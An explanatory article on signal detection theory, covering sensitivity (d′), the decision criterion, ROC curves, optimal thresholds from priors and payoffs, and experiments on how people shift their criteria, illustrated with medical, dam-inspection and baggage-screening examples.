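# Signal Detection Theory: Separating Sensitivity from the Alarm Threshold, with Application to AI Risk

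## What does signal detection theory measure?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how a judge decides from uncertain evidence whether something is there. The judge may be a person listening for a faint tone, a radiologist reading a scan, a jury or a smoke detector. Engineers and psychologists developed the theory in the early 1950s, and people now use it in psychology, medicine, weather forecasting and machine learning. It describes a judge's performance with two numbers. Sensitivity measures how well the judge can tell whether the thing is present or absent. The criterion measures how much evidence the judge requires before saying "yes". Two people may disagree about whether to raise an alarm over a shadow on an X-ray or an advanced AI system because they differ in sensitivity, criterion or both, and a count of right and wrong answers is not enough to tell which.

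### Four outcomes, two curves and a line

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* starts with the example of someone looking down a street on a foggy night, who hears what might be footsteps and gets a vague impression of a figure. Detection theorists call the state of the world "signal" if a person is coming and "noise" if nobody is. The watcher says "yes" or "no" in either state, so there are four possible outcomes.

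| | Watcher says "yes" | Watcher says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is there (signal) | Hit | Miss |
| Nobody is there (noise) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of signal occasions on which the watcher says "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the same share for noise occasions. These two rates give all the information in the table, since a watcher who hits on 84% of signal occasions must miss on the other 16%.

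In the theory, the watcher's brain combines the footsteps, the outline and perhaps a trace of perfume into a single number, the strength of the evidence. That number varies from night to night even when the facts stay the same. Some of the variation comes from changes in the fog, and some from the watcher's nerve cells, which respond differently to the same stimulus on different occasions. Heeger's lecture notes, *Signal Detection Theory*, give the example of a hypothetical radiologist with nerve cells that respond to tumours. These cells might fire 10 times a second after one glance at a healthy lung and 40 times a second after another glance at the same lung.

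A diagram of this has two bell curves above a horizontal line that runs from weak evidence at the left to strong evidence at the right. One curve shows how often each strength of evidence occurs when nobody is there. The other has the same shape but sits further to the right, and shows how often each strength occurs when somebody is. The two curves overlap, and an observation from the overlap could have come from either state.

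The criterion is a vertical line that cuts through both curves. The watcher says "yes" to anything on its right and "no" to anything on its left. The hit rate is the part of the signal curve to the right of the line, and the false-alarm rate is the part of the noise curve to the right of it. Moving the line left makes the criterion more lenient and raises both rates, while moving it right makes the criterion stricter and lowers them. As long as the curves overlap, no position avoids both misses and false alarms.

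In Heeger's example, two radiologists with equally good training look at the same scan but set different criteria for reporting a tumour. One thinks that an early diagnosis may save a life and that a false alarm leads only to a routine biopsy. The other dislikes unnecessary surgery and expects the next check-up to pick up any real tumour. The best criterion depends on how common tumours are and on how good or bad each outcome is. More practice, or a second test such as an MRI scan, separates the curves, so both kinds of error become rarer.

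Most of the literature calls a strict criterion "conservative" and a lenient one "liberal". These terms can mislead, because a "conservative" judge is slow to say "yes" and therefore slow to warn, while a person ordinarily called cautious about a danger has a lenient criterion.

### From two rates to d′ and c

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves divided by their standard deviation, a measure of width. About 68% of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its peak. Experimenters can't observe a judge's curves directly, so they estimate d′ from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F.

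The z-score makes this possible. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve (peak at 0, standard deviation 1) that has the share p of the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.98) is about 2.05. Any spreadsheet will compute it. The two formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The formulas for d′ and c follow from the picture. If the noise curve peaks at 0 and we measure in standard deviations, the signal curve peaks at d′. The share of the noise curve to the right of the criterion, k, is F, so k = −z(F). The share of the signal curve to the right of k is H, and k lies k − d′ from that curve's peak, so k − d′ = −z(H). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′ = z(H) − z(F). The midpoint between the peaks is d′/2, and c is the criterion's distance from that midpoint, so c = k − d′/2 = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

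A c of zero therefore means that the judge's miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. Positive values indicate a strict criterion and negative values a lenient one. Some texts leave off the minus sign, and Landy measures the criterion from the peak of the noise curve, so values from different texts are not always comparable. In Landy's worked example, an observer says "yes" on 47 of 60 signal trials and 21 of 60 noise trials. The hit rate is 0.783 and the false-alarm rate is 0.35, with z-scores of 0.784 and −0.385, so d′ is 1.17. Measured from the midpoint between the two peaks, c is −0.20, a slightly lenient criterion.

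Suppose two judges in a memory experiment each study 25 faces, then see them again mixed with 25 new ones and say whether each face is old or new. The signal is an old face. Judge A correctly calls 21 of the 25 old faces old and wrongly calls 4 of the 25 new faces old. Judge B says "old" much more readily.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 98% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 50% |
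| Percent correct | 84 | 74 |
| d′ | 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.99 | 2.05 − 0 = 2.05 |
| c | 0 | −1.03 |

Under the detection model, judges A and B remember equally well, each with a d′ of about 2. Percent correct makes judge A's memory seem ten points better, but that gap comes entirely from judge B's criterion, which is one standard deviation to the lenient side of the midpoint.

Another fault of percent correct is that it depends on how often the event occurs. *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* (Swets, 1986) recounts that John Finley scored his tornado predictions this way, and that a contemporary named Gilbert pointed out the problem in the 1880s. If tornadoes strike on 2% of days, a forecaster who never predicts one is right 98% of the time without distinguishing tornado days from other days.

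Estimating sensitivity also requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Heeger describes a Boston commission that examined 10,000 medical cases and judged that doctors had handled 100 of them very badly. Patients had sued in only 20 of those 100. Ralph Nader and others concluded that people do not sue doctors enough, but interpreting the 20% hit rate also requires knowing how often patients sued in the 9,900 cases of acceptable care. If they had sued in 2% of those cases, d′ would be about 1.2 and c about 1.4, which would suggest that patients recognise bad care fairly well but seldom sue. If they had sued in 20%, d′ would be zero, and lawsuits would be unrelated to the quality of care.

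Small samples can produce hit or false-alarm rates of 0 or 1. d′ then has no finite value, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. For example, an observer with 20 correct rejections and no false alarms has a false-alarm rate of zero. A common correction adds half a trial to both the false-alarm and correct-rejection counts, which makes the rate 0.5/21, or 2.4%. Landy reports a less biased version that adds half a trial to all four counts, including hits and misses, whatever the data. In his example, it lowers d′ only from 1.17 to 1.15. With extreme rates and few trials, d′ depends much more on the correction.

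The formulas give a d′ and a c for almost any pair of hit and false-alarm rates, even when the theory describes the judge badly. Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, point out that the model has two unknowns and a single experiment yields two numbers, so the fit is always perfect and is no evidence that the model is correct. Testing the model requires several pairs of rates from the same judge.

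### The ROC curve

Several pairs are easiest to examine on a plot in which each pair is a point, placed further right for more false alarms and higher up for more hits. If a judge's sensitivity stays fixed while the criterion moves, the points trace a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). A very strict criterion puts the judge near the bottom left corner, with few hits and few false alarms, while a very lenient one puts the judge near the top right, with many of both. A judge who cannot tell signal from noise stays on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and the curve bows further towards the top left corner as d′ grows. Judges A and B are on the same ROC curve, as is a third, stricter judge with 50% hits and 2% false alarms.

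Experimenters can get several points on the curve from one person by asking for a stricter or more lenient standard, changing the rewards, or changing the share of trials that contain a signal. Asking for confidence ratings is quicker. Suppose an observer answers each trial on a five-point scale from "sure it is absent" to "sure it is present". The experimenter counts only the top answer as a "yes", then the top two, then the top three, then the top four, and gets four points on the curve from one session.

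The area under the ROC curve summarizes sensitivity in a single number that does not depend on any one criterion. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, and a d′ of 2 corresponds to about 0.92. The area under a judge's yes/no curve also equals the share of correct answers that judge would give when shown two items at once, one with the signal and one without, and asked which has it. The two are equal because each is the average, over all signal items, of the fraction of noise items that are weaker, which is the chance that the signal item is the stronger of the pair.

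### Curves of unequal width

All of this assumes two bell curves of the same width. If the widths are equal, plotting the ROC in z-scores instead of rates gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Swets gathered ROC data from experiments on the senses and memory, and from aptitude testing, lie detection, weather forecasting and medical diagnosis. The lines were straight, as the theory predicts, but most of their slopes were between 0.7 and 1.0, and a few were as low as 0.5 or as high as 1.5.

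The slope is the width of the noise distribution divided by the width of the signal distribution, so a slope below 1 means that the evidence varies more when the signal is present. In that case, d′ changes with the criterion even when sensitivity is fixed. In an illustration from Swets, d′ computed from single points on one ROC falls from about 2.7 at the strict end to about 1.3 at the lenient end. Two judges at those ends would appear to differ greatly in skill when they differed only in criterion. Near the middle of the ROC the error is much smaller, around 20 to 25%. Swets graded the available indices, giving d′ a C and the few that allow the slope to vary a B, and recommended the area under an ROC fitted to at least four points.

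Ashby and Wenger are less comfortable with the unequal-width model. When the signal curve is wider than the noise curve, it is higher at the far left as well as the far right, so extremely weak evidence would be a reason to say "yes". A judge with a single criterion would then have an ROC that dips below the diagonal in the top right corner, but measured curves do not bend that way. The objection is sound as a point about what goes on in the judge, but it matters less for measurement. With a slope of 0.7 and peaks 1.5 signal-widths apart, the dip begins only when the false-alarm rate is within one in a million of 100%, where nobody has data.

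### All-or-none evidence

Older theories, called threshold models, assume that the judge is in either a "detect" or a "no-detect" state, rather than having graded evidence. In the simplest version, noise never produces the "detect" state, so every false alarm is a guess. The right measure of skill is then the hit rate corrected for guessing, (H − F)/(1 − F). For the two judges of faces, this gives 0.81 for judge A and 0.96 for judge B.

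Percent correct ranks A higher, the guessing correction ranks B higher, and d′ ranks them equally. Swets argues that every index of accuracy assumes some theory, and that we should choose between indices by comparing the ROC each one implies with the ROCs people actually produce. Percent correct and the guessing correction both imply straight lines on ordinary axes. Measured ROCs are curved and reach both the lower-left and upper-right corners of the graph, while neither straight line reaches both. These results strongly support graded evidence and a movable criterion, at least across the wide range of tasks that Swets collected.

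The choice can change estimates of how sensitive a sense organ is. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a 2024 study of the dimmest light that mice can see, used the guessing correction and found that the estimated threshold fell as a mouse's false-alarm rate rose (correlation −0.88), so mice that responded more readily appeared more sensitive to light.

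### History

The bell curves are the oldest part of the theory. In 1860 the German psychologist Gustav Fechner considered why people who lift two slightly different weights sometimes call the lighter one heavier. He supposed that the feeling of each weight varies between lifts in the same bell-shaped pattern that Carl Friedrich Gauss had found in errors of physical measurement. Link (1994), in *Rediscovering the Past*, argues that this was already a detection theory except that it lacked response bias, and that Fechner never got the credit. In 1927 Louis Thurstone extended the method to qualities that have no physical scale, such as preferences between brands. The criterion came from statistics and wartime decisions. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had distinguished the two errors of a statistical test in 1933, and Ashby and Wenger trace the words "hit", "miss" and "false alarm" to decisions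 such as whether to drop a depth charge on a possible submarine. Groups at the University of Michigan and MIT then combined these ideas. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, asked how an observer who receives a fluctuating voltage should decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise, and designed the ROC graph for this problem. In the same year Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, applied the theory to people looking for spots of light against a lit background. Psychologists had until then mostly treated the threshold as a fixed property of the eye or ear, but Tanner and Swets treated it as a decision. David Green and John Swets's 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, spread that view to the rest of psychology.

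## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

If the threshold is a decision, as Tanner and Swets argued, then some thresholds are better than others. Their 1954 paper included a formula for the best threshold, assuming that the observer wants the highest average payoff over many decisions.

That average is called the expected value. To calculate it for an option, we multiply each possible payoff by its probability and add the results. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give the example of a commuter who could cycle to work. Cycling earns 100 points on a dry day, loses 10 in light rain and loses 90 in heavy rain. If the chance of dry weather is 50% and the chances of light and heavy rain are 25% each, cycling has an expected value of 50 − 2.5 − 22.5 = 25 points.

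### From payoffs to a criterion

An observer who has to say "yes" or "no" can compare the two answers in the same way. Let p be the posterior probability, which is how likely the signal is once the observer has taken the evidence into account. Then:

expected value of "yes" = p × (value of a hit) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

expected value of "no" = (1 − p) × (value of a correct rejection) − p × (cost of a miss)

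"Yes" is the better answer when its expected value is higher. Moving the terms with p to one side and the terms with 1 − p to the other gives:

p × (value of a hit + cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)

Each bracket is the gap between the right answer and the wrong one. The left-hand bracket is how much the answer matters when the signal is present, and the right-hand bracket is how much it matters when there is only noise. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by the left-hand bracket gives:

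p / (1 − p) > (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

The left side is now the posterior odds of a signal. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under signal than under noise, or the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the noise curve at that point. Moving the prior odds to the right side gives the rule that Tanner and Swets published. The observer should say "yes" when the likelihood ratio exceeds β (beta), where:

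β = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

In a typical laboratory experiment, half the trials contain a signal and all errors are equally bad, so β is 1 and the best criterion is where the two curves cross. If errors are equally bad but signals are rare, β equals the prior odds against a signal, and following the rule gives the highest possible percentage of correct answers.

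To find where β falls on the evidence scale, we need the shape of the curves. Let x be the strength of the evidence, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the peaks. The signal curve then peaks at d′/2 and the noise curve at −d′/2. Their heights at x are proportional to e^(−(x − d′/2)²/2) and e^(−(x + d′/2)²/2). When we divide the first by the second, the squared terms cancel and leave e^(d′x). Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the criterion:

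c = ln β / d′

A β above 1 gives a strict criterion, and a β below 1 a lenient one. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the shifts that priors and payoffs each cause in the best criterion add up. Landy reports that real observers usually move their criteria in the right direction but not far enough.

The formula for c requires bell curves of equal width. Landy (2025) points out in *Statistical Decision Theory + Signal Detection Theory* that comparing the likelihood ratio with β is the best rule whatever shape the two distributions have. The slope of the ROC curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at the criterion that produces that point, so the best point on the curve is where the slope is β. This point is near the steep bottom left for a high β and near the flat top right for a low one.

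### The same rule as a probability

The observer can also skip β and compare the posterior probability with a fixed cut-off. Solving the inequality above for p gives the probability threshold, p*. In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published this version of the rule for doctors who have to decide whether to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as:

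p* = 1 / (1 + B/H)

B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. In detection theory terms, B is the value of a hit plus the cost of a miss, and H is the value of a correct rejection plus the cost of a false alarm.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example that assigns a cost to each of the four outcomes: 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for a detected and treated disease, 5 for an unneeded intervention, and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. B is 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5, so p* is 5/(5 + 80), or 5.9%. Even a hit has a cost, because some patients die despite treatment, but the threshold depends only on the difference in cost between treating and not treating.

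The prior and d′ affect the decision only through the posterior, not through the threshold p*. On the probability scale, the observer's estimate of the danger is therefore separate from the point at which it justifies action.

The formula also shows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, as implied by a given threshold. If correct answers are given a value of zero, a person who acts only when the probability is above p* is treating a miss as (1 − p*)/p* times as bad as a false alarm. For example, someone who would evacuate a building for a 1% chance of fire, but not for a smaller chance, is treating a missed fire as 99 times as bad as a needless evacuation.

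### Two inspectors

Suppose two inspectors, Lena and Stefan, check dams for internal leaks. One dam in ten has a leak, and both inspectors know this. They read the same instruments equally well, with a d′ of 1.5. Sounding the alarm means draining the reservoir. Lena thinks missing a leak is 20 times as bad as draining a reservoir unnecessarily. Stefan thinks the two errors are equally bad. Both treat correct decisions as neither good nor bad.

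The prior odds are 9 to 1 against a leak, so Lena's β is 9 × 1/20 = 0.45 and her c is ln 0.45 / 1.5 = −0.53. The signal curve peaks 0.75 standard deviations to the right of the midpoint, so her criterion is 1.28 standard deviations below that peak, and 90% of the signal curve is to the right of the criterion. The criterion is also 0.22 standard deviations above the peak of the noise curve, so 41% of the noise curve is to the right of it. The same steps give Stefan's numbers.

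| | Lena | Stefan |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | 20 | 1 |
| β | 0.45 | 9 |
| c | −0.53 | 1.46 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 24% |
| False-alarm rate | 41% | 1.3% |
| p* | 4.8% | 50% |

Of 1,000 dams inspected, 100 leak. Lena finds 90 of the leaks and drains the reservoirs behind 372 sound dams. Stefan finds 24 and drains the reservoirs behind 12 sound dams. Each inspector does better when the errors are weighted by their own standards. If a false alarm counts as 1 point and a miss as 20, Lena's errors total about 570 points and Stefan's more than 1,500. If both errors count as 1 point, Lena's total about 380 and Stefan's 88.

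Suppose the readings from one dam are twice as probable if it has a leak as if it is sound. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the posterior odds of a leak are 2 × 1/9, or 2 to 9, and the probability is 2/11, about 18%. Both inspectors reach this figure. It is above Lena's threshold of 4.8% and below Stefan's 50%, so Lena drains the reservoir and Stefan does not.

They already agree on what the readings show, so discussing the readings further will not settle this. At odds of 2 to 9, draining is the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. They only need to agree on whether it is, not on the exact ratio.

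Lena's prior of 10% is above her p* before she looks at any instrument. So she drains the reservoir by default, and holds back only when the readings are strong enough evidence against a leak that the likelihood ratio is below 0.45.

### Prior, sensitivity and payoffs

The criterion is a point on the evidence scale. Its best position depends on d′ and on β, which multiplies the prior odds by the payoffs, so people with very different beliefs and values can end up with the same criterion. We can tell from Lena's and Stefan's criteria who minds false alarms more and who minds misses more only because they have the same prior and the same d′. Suppose two more inspectors, Marta and Idris, also have a d′ of 1.5. Marta believes that half of all dams leak, but thinks that draining a sound reservoir is nine times as bad as missing a leak. Idris has the same values as Lena, but believes that only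 one dam in 181 leaks.

| | Prior | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | p* | β | c | Posterior when the likelihood ratio is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stefan | 10% | 1 | 50% | 9 | 1.46 | 18% |
| Marta | 50% | 1/9 | 90% | 9 | 1.46 | 67% |
| Idris | 0.55% | 20 | 4.8% | 9 | 1.46 | 1.1% |

Given the same dams, all three have a 24% hit rate and a 1.3% false alarm rate, and nobody could tell them apart by their alarms. But Marta leaves a dam full even when she thinks it probably leaks, while Idris would drain any dam with a 5% chance of a leak. Idris and Lena have the same values, but their criteria are two standard deviations apart because their priors differ. So we can't tell from two people's criteria alone whether they have the same values.

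Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, show the same thing by simulating an observer who judges whether faces are angry. The observer has a d′ of 2. When half the faces are angry, and each right answer gains 10 points and each wrong answer loses 10, the best c is 0. It rises to 0.4 when only 30% of the faces are angry. It also rises to 0.4 when half the faces are angry but a false alarm loses 15 points and a miss loses only 1. Both changes together raise it to 0.8, as the additive formula predicts.

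In the simulation, the best criterion can also lower the percentage of correct answers. With the unequal costs and half the faces angry, a c of 0 gives 84% correct and 7.1 points per decision, while a c of 0.4 gives 82% correct and 7.5 points. This conflict does not arise when only the share of angry faces changes, because percent correct depends on how common the signal is but not on the costs of errors.

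Priors and payoffs are often reasons to move the criterion in opposite directions. In Landy's example of airport baggage screening, bombs are very rare, which is a reason for a strict criterion. But a missed bomb may destroy an aircraft, while a false alarm only means a closer search of a suitcase, and that difference is a reason for a lenient criterion. If one suitcase in a million contained a bomb, the two considerations would cancel out only if a miss were about a million times as bad as a false alarm.

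The third difference between observers is sensitivity. It does not change β, but it changes c, which is ln β divided by d′. In another of Lynn and Barrett's simulations, where β is always 4, an observer with a d′ of 2.0 should have a c of 0.7, and one with a d′ of 1.1 should have a c of 1.2. Less sensitive observers should rely more on what they knew and cared about beforehand. Lynn and Barrett compare this to walking barefoot through a cluttered room. When the lights go down, people walk more slowly and treat more shadows as obstacles, even though there are no more obstacles than before and stepping on one hurts just as much.

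An extreme criterion can therefore be the right response to poor sensitivity. A psychologist who finds both in a group of patients might diagnose two impairments when the only one is poor sensitivity. Patients with poor sensitivity and an ordinary criterion may have two problems, since they have not adjusted their criterion to compensate.

Better evidence also reduces disagreement between people whose values differ. With a d′ of 1.5, Lena and Stefan disagree about 43% of dams. If better instruments raised d′ to 3, they would disagree about only about 10%, even though neither had changed their mind about how bad a miss is. If the instruments stopped working and d′ fell to zero, Lena would drain every reservoir and Stefan would drain none.

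Engineers can measure d′ and count leaks, but measurement cannot determine how many needless drainings are as bad as one missed leak. Scurich (2022), in a report on screening airline passengers, calls the acceptable trade-off between the two kinds of error an inherently subjective value judgment. The theory combines that judgment with the base rate and the accuracy of the screening to set the threshold. Scurich objects that security officials currently make the judgment implicitly, and that the result may neither make flying as safe as possible nor be acceptable to everyone it affects.

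### What the payoffs have to include

Payoffs are not purely a matter of values, however, because the value of a hit depends on whether the response works. Djulbegovic and colleagues include this in a more detailed version of the threshold:

p* = (weight on treatment harm × risk of harm from treatment) / (share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents × risk of a bad outcome if untreated)

Suppose a disease kills 20% of untreated patients, and a drug prevents half of those deaths but kills 1% of the people who take it. If all deaths count equally, p* is 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.2), or 10%. If the drug prevented every death from the disease, p* would be 5%, so two people with the same values can have different thresholds if they disagree about how well the drug works. Either threshold would double for a patient who thought dying from the drug was twice as bad as dying from the disease.

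The formula also assumes that probabilities and payoffs are separate quantities, and Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that doctors often violate this assumption. Patients who have had a blood clot may take blood thinners to prevent another, and doctors diagnose a recurrence only when a scan shows a new clot. If the "disease" is the new clot, the calculation counts the chance of a clot twice, as the probability of disease and as the harm of leaving it untreated. They propose treating the patient's tendency to form clots as certain and asking how large the risk of a new clot must be to justify treatment. That threshold is the risk of harm from treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. If blood thinners caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, and the two outcomes were equally bad, the threshold would be 2.5%.

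Pauker and Kassirer's model also assumes that payoffs are finite, as Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi note in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*. As the harm from a miss grows, p* approaches zero, and if the harm were infinite, any nonzero probability of a signal would justify the alarm. This is unlikely to be a problem in medicine, but it matters when the miss is a catastrophe such as human extinction.

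Expected value also ignores how widely the outcomes vary. In the commuter example, driving and cycling both have an expected value of 25 points, but the worst outcome is a loss of 50 points for driving and 90 for cycling. Someone who dislikes large losses would drive. Economists usually handle this by replacing the points with utilities, numbers that measure how much each outcome matters to the person choosing. The rest of the derivation stays the same.

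### When the observer can look again

Lena and Stefan had to decide from the readings they had, but an observer can often gather more evidence first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaces the single cut-off with two for this case. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two, where the result could change the decision.

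The range of probabilities in which a test is worth using depends on the payoffs as well as on the test. Suppose a new test for leaks is positive for 90% of leaking dams and 10% of sound ones, and costs nothing. A positive result multiplies the odds of a leak by 9 and a negative result divides them by 9. Stefan, whose p* is 50%, should use the test when the probability of a leak is between 10% and 90%. Lena, whose p* is 4.8%, should use it between 0.55% and 31%. A cost or risk from testing would narrow both ranges. At a 60% probability of a leak, Stefan should wait for the test and Lena should start draining.

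## Do thresholds move while sensitivity stays the same?

The formula for the best criterion describes an ideal judge whose d′ stays the same when priors and payoffs move the criterion. To test how well this describes real judges, experimenters keep the stimulus the same and change how often the signal occurs or what each answer earns. They then check whether the judge's hit and false-alarm rates stay on one ROC curve, and how close the judge's criterion is to the best one.

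### One curve, several criteria

Green and Swets describe experiments of this kind in their 1966 textbook. A listener heard bursts of noise, some of which contained a faint tone, and said "yes" or "no" after each one. In one series, the experimenters varied the share of bursts with a tone between 10% and 90%. In another, they kept it at 50% and varied the rewards and penalties. The hit and false-alarm rates rose together as tones became more common or hits more valuable, and the points lay close to one ROC curve. Anyone who looked only at the hit rates would have thought the listener's hearing had improved.

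Later experiments have often given the same result. In *Prior Information Shapes Perceptual Confidence* (2025), 75 people saw a cue before each trial indicating a high, low or random probability of a signal. The average c was −0.03 after the high-probability cue, 0.42 after the random one and 0.70 after the low one. Average d′ did not differ significantly between the cues (p ≈ 0.25).

People can also learn the odds on their own. In *Counterfactual Reasoning Underlies the Learning of Priors in Decision Making*, Zylberberg, Wolpert and Shadlen (2018) asked people whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, and changed the odds of each direction every 15 to 42 trials. Participants weren't told the odds or whether their answers were right, yet they gradually came to favour the more common direction and became more accurate.

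But d′ does not always stay fixed. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed 319 online participants two squares for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and asked which had more. On some trials a cue told participants that one side was three times as likely to be correct, or that a correct answer on that side would earn three points instead of one. The criterion here measures a preference for one side over the other. When the cue favoured a side, d′ was lower than with a neutral cue, by about 0.3 if a probability cue came before the squares and by 0.1 to 0.2 in the other conditions. In three of the four conditions, people who shifted their criteria further tended to lose more d′.

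Zheng and colleagues explain this by proposing that the criterion jitters from trial to trial, and jitters more the further it is from neutral. The experimenter cannot tell this jitter from extra spread in the evidence, so it makes the two bell curves look wider. If the jitter is bell-shaped with standard deviation s, the measured d′ is the true d′ divided by √(1 + s²). With s at 0.75, a true d′ of 1.5 is measured as 1.2. A modest fall in d′ alongside a large shift in criterion is therefore weak evidence that the judge's sight or hearing has worsened.

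### Shifts that stop short

Zheng and colleagues also worked out the best criterion for each person's d′. The table gives the median criteria for cues that favoured the left-hand square. Cues that favoured the right gave similar results in the other direction.

| Cue | Actual c | Best c | Actual as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, before the squares | 0.58 | 0.76 | 76% |
| Probability, after the squares | 0.75 | 0.95 | 79% |
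| Reward, before the squares | 0.19 | 0.69 | 28% |
| Reward, after the squares | 0.30 | 0.73 | 41% |

The shortfall for rewards is large. The shortfall for probabilities is less certain because the cues' stated odds were 3 to 1, but they were right on only 66% of trials, or about 2 to 1. The typical participant shifted their criterion slightly too far for the actual odds. But participants got no feedback, and their criteria were the same in both halves of the experiment, so they were probably relying on the stated odds.

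Psychologists call this under-adjustment "conservatism". The term is unrelated to a "conservative" criterion, which means a strict one. A judge who under-adjusts keeps the criterion too close to neutral, so it may be too lenient or too strict.

People might be choosing the best criteria for distorted versions of the odds and rewards, but in one study their criteria were not close even to those. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, describes such distortions. With typical values from earlier studies, a reward three times as large feels only about twice as large, and odds of 3 to 1 feel like 1.7 to 1. The study, Ackermann and Landy (2015), *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, measured each person's distortions in a separate task with lotteries for up to $50. The same people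 then looked for a faint pattern that could appear in either of two places, with different odds and rewards for each place.

A better predictor was how steeply a person's subjective gain rose as the criterion moved away from neutral. People seemed to shift their criterion in proportion to what they stood to gain, which is often little. For example, a judge with a d′ of 1.5 might choose between two equally likely answers, one worth 3 points when correct and the other 1. A neutral criterion earns an average of 1.55 points per trial, and the best criterion, 0.73 standard deviations away, earns 1.65. A shift of only 0.25 standard deviations earns 1.61, about 60% of the available gain.

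In this example the best criterion also lowers the share of correct answers from 77% to 72%. People who dislike being wrong may give up some points to be right more often. This would explain why rewards shift their criteria less than probabilities do, since adjusting to the odds makes a judge right more often.

Overconfidence could also keep the criterion too close to neutral. The best criterion is ln β divided by d′, so a judge with a d′ of 1 who believes it is 1.5 will move the criterion only two-thirds as far as they should. Overconfidence alone would produce the same shortfall for rewards as for probabilities, so it cannot explain why the two shortfalls differ.

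### Priors and payoffs together

Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, changed the odds (priors) and the rewards (payoffs) at the same time to see whether the two threshold shifts add up as they do in the formula. Ten observers, including three of the researchers, judged whether a small striped patch tilted left or right. Each completed seven sessions of 700 trials, with the difficulty set to give a d′ of about 1. Eight of the ten under-adjusted to both priors and payoffs. Of these, five under-adjusted significantly more to payoffs and one significantly more to priors.

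In two of the sessions, one tilt was three times as common as the other but earned half as many points. At a d′ of 1, the best criterion shifts by 1.10 to favour the common tilt if only the odds differ, and by 0.69 to favour the rare tilt if only the rewards differ. When both differ, the best criterion is 0.41 from neutral, favouring the common tilt. The observers' criteria differed from the sum of the shifts they had made for odds and rewards separately (p = 0.039), mostly because of four of the ten.

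Landy, who co-wrote the study, states in his lecture slides that human behaviour does not show the additivity in the formula. Four people out of ten is weak evidence for such a general claim. The study also left out sessions in which the odds and the rewards favoured the same answer, so it tests additivity only when the two conflict.

In these sessions, three observers moved their criterion past the best one, towards the one that would have maximized their accuracy. A preference for accuracy can explain this, but a reluctance to move away from the neutral criterion cannot. Locke and colleagues think several causes probably act together.

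Locke and colleagues were mainly interested in confidence. After each answer, the observers rated their confidence as high or low. An ideal observer would let the odds affect this rating but not the rewards, because a reward does not make an answer any more likely to be true. Locke and colleagues give the example of a pilot who sees a vague shape in the fog that may be a mountain. The pilot should turn, because a collision would be terrible, but should not become surer that the mountain is there. Only one of the ten observers came close to this ideal. Of the others, some ignored both the odds and the rewards, and many let both affect their confidence, so they tended to be more confident in an answer because it paid more.

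### Rare targets

In these experiments, one answer was at most a few times more likely than the other. But airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are nearly always absent. In a 2005 study in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked observers to search cluttered pictures for a tool among other objects. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

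Observers also say "absent" faster when targets are rare, so the extra misses could have come from haste. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert tested this in 2010 with simulated baggage searches. When 98% of the bags contained a target, false alarms rose, but observers did not rush their frequent "present" answers. In a second experiment, the share of bags with targets rose and fell over 1,000 trials. The observers' criterion became more lenient as targets became more common and stricter as they became rarer, while d′ did not change. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that rarity changes both how much evidence observers need before calling an item a target and how long they search before giving up. The standard theory does not model the decision to give up, because it assumes that the observer already has the evidence.

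According to the formula, using a stricter criterion when targets are rare maximises the proportion of correct answers, so the extra misses are a mistake only because of the harm that missing a weapon or tumour can do. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of getting observers to adopt a better criterion, and most failed. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the observers kept the better criterion when targets became rare again.

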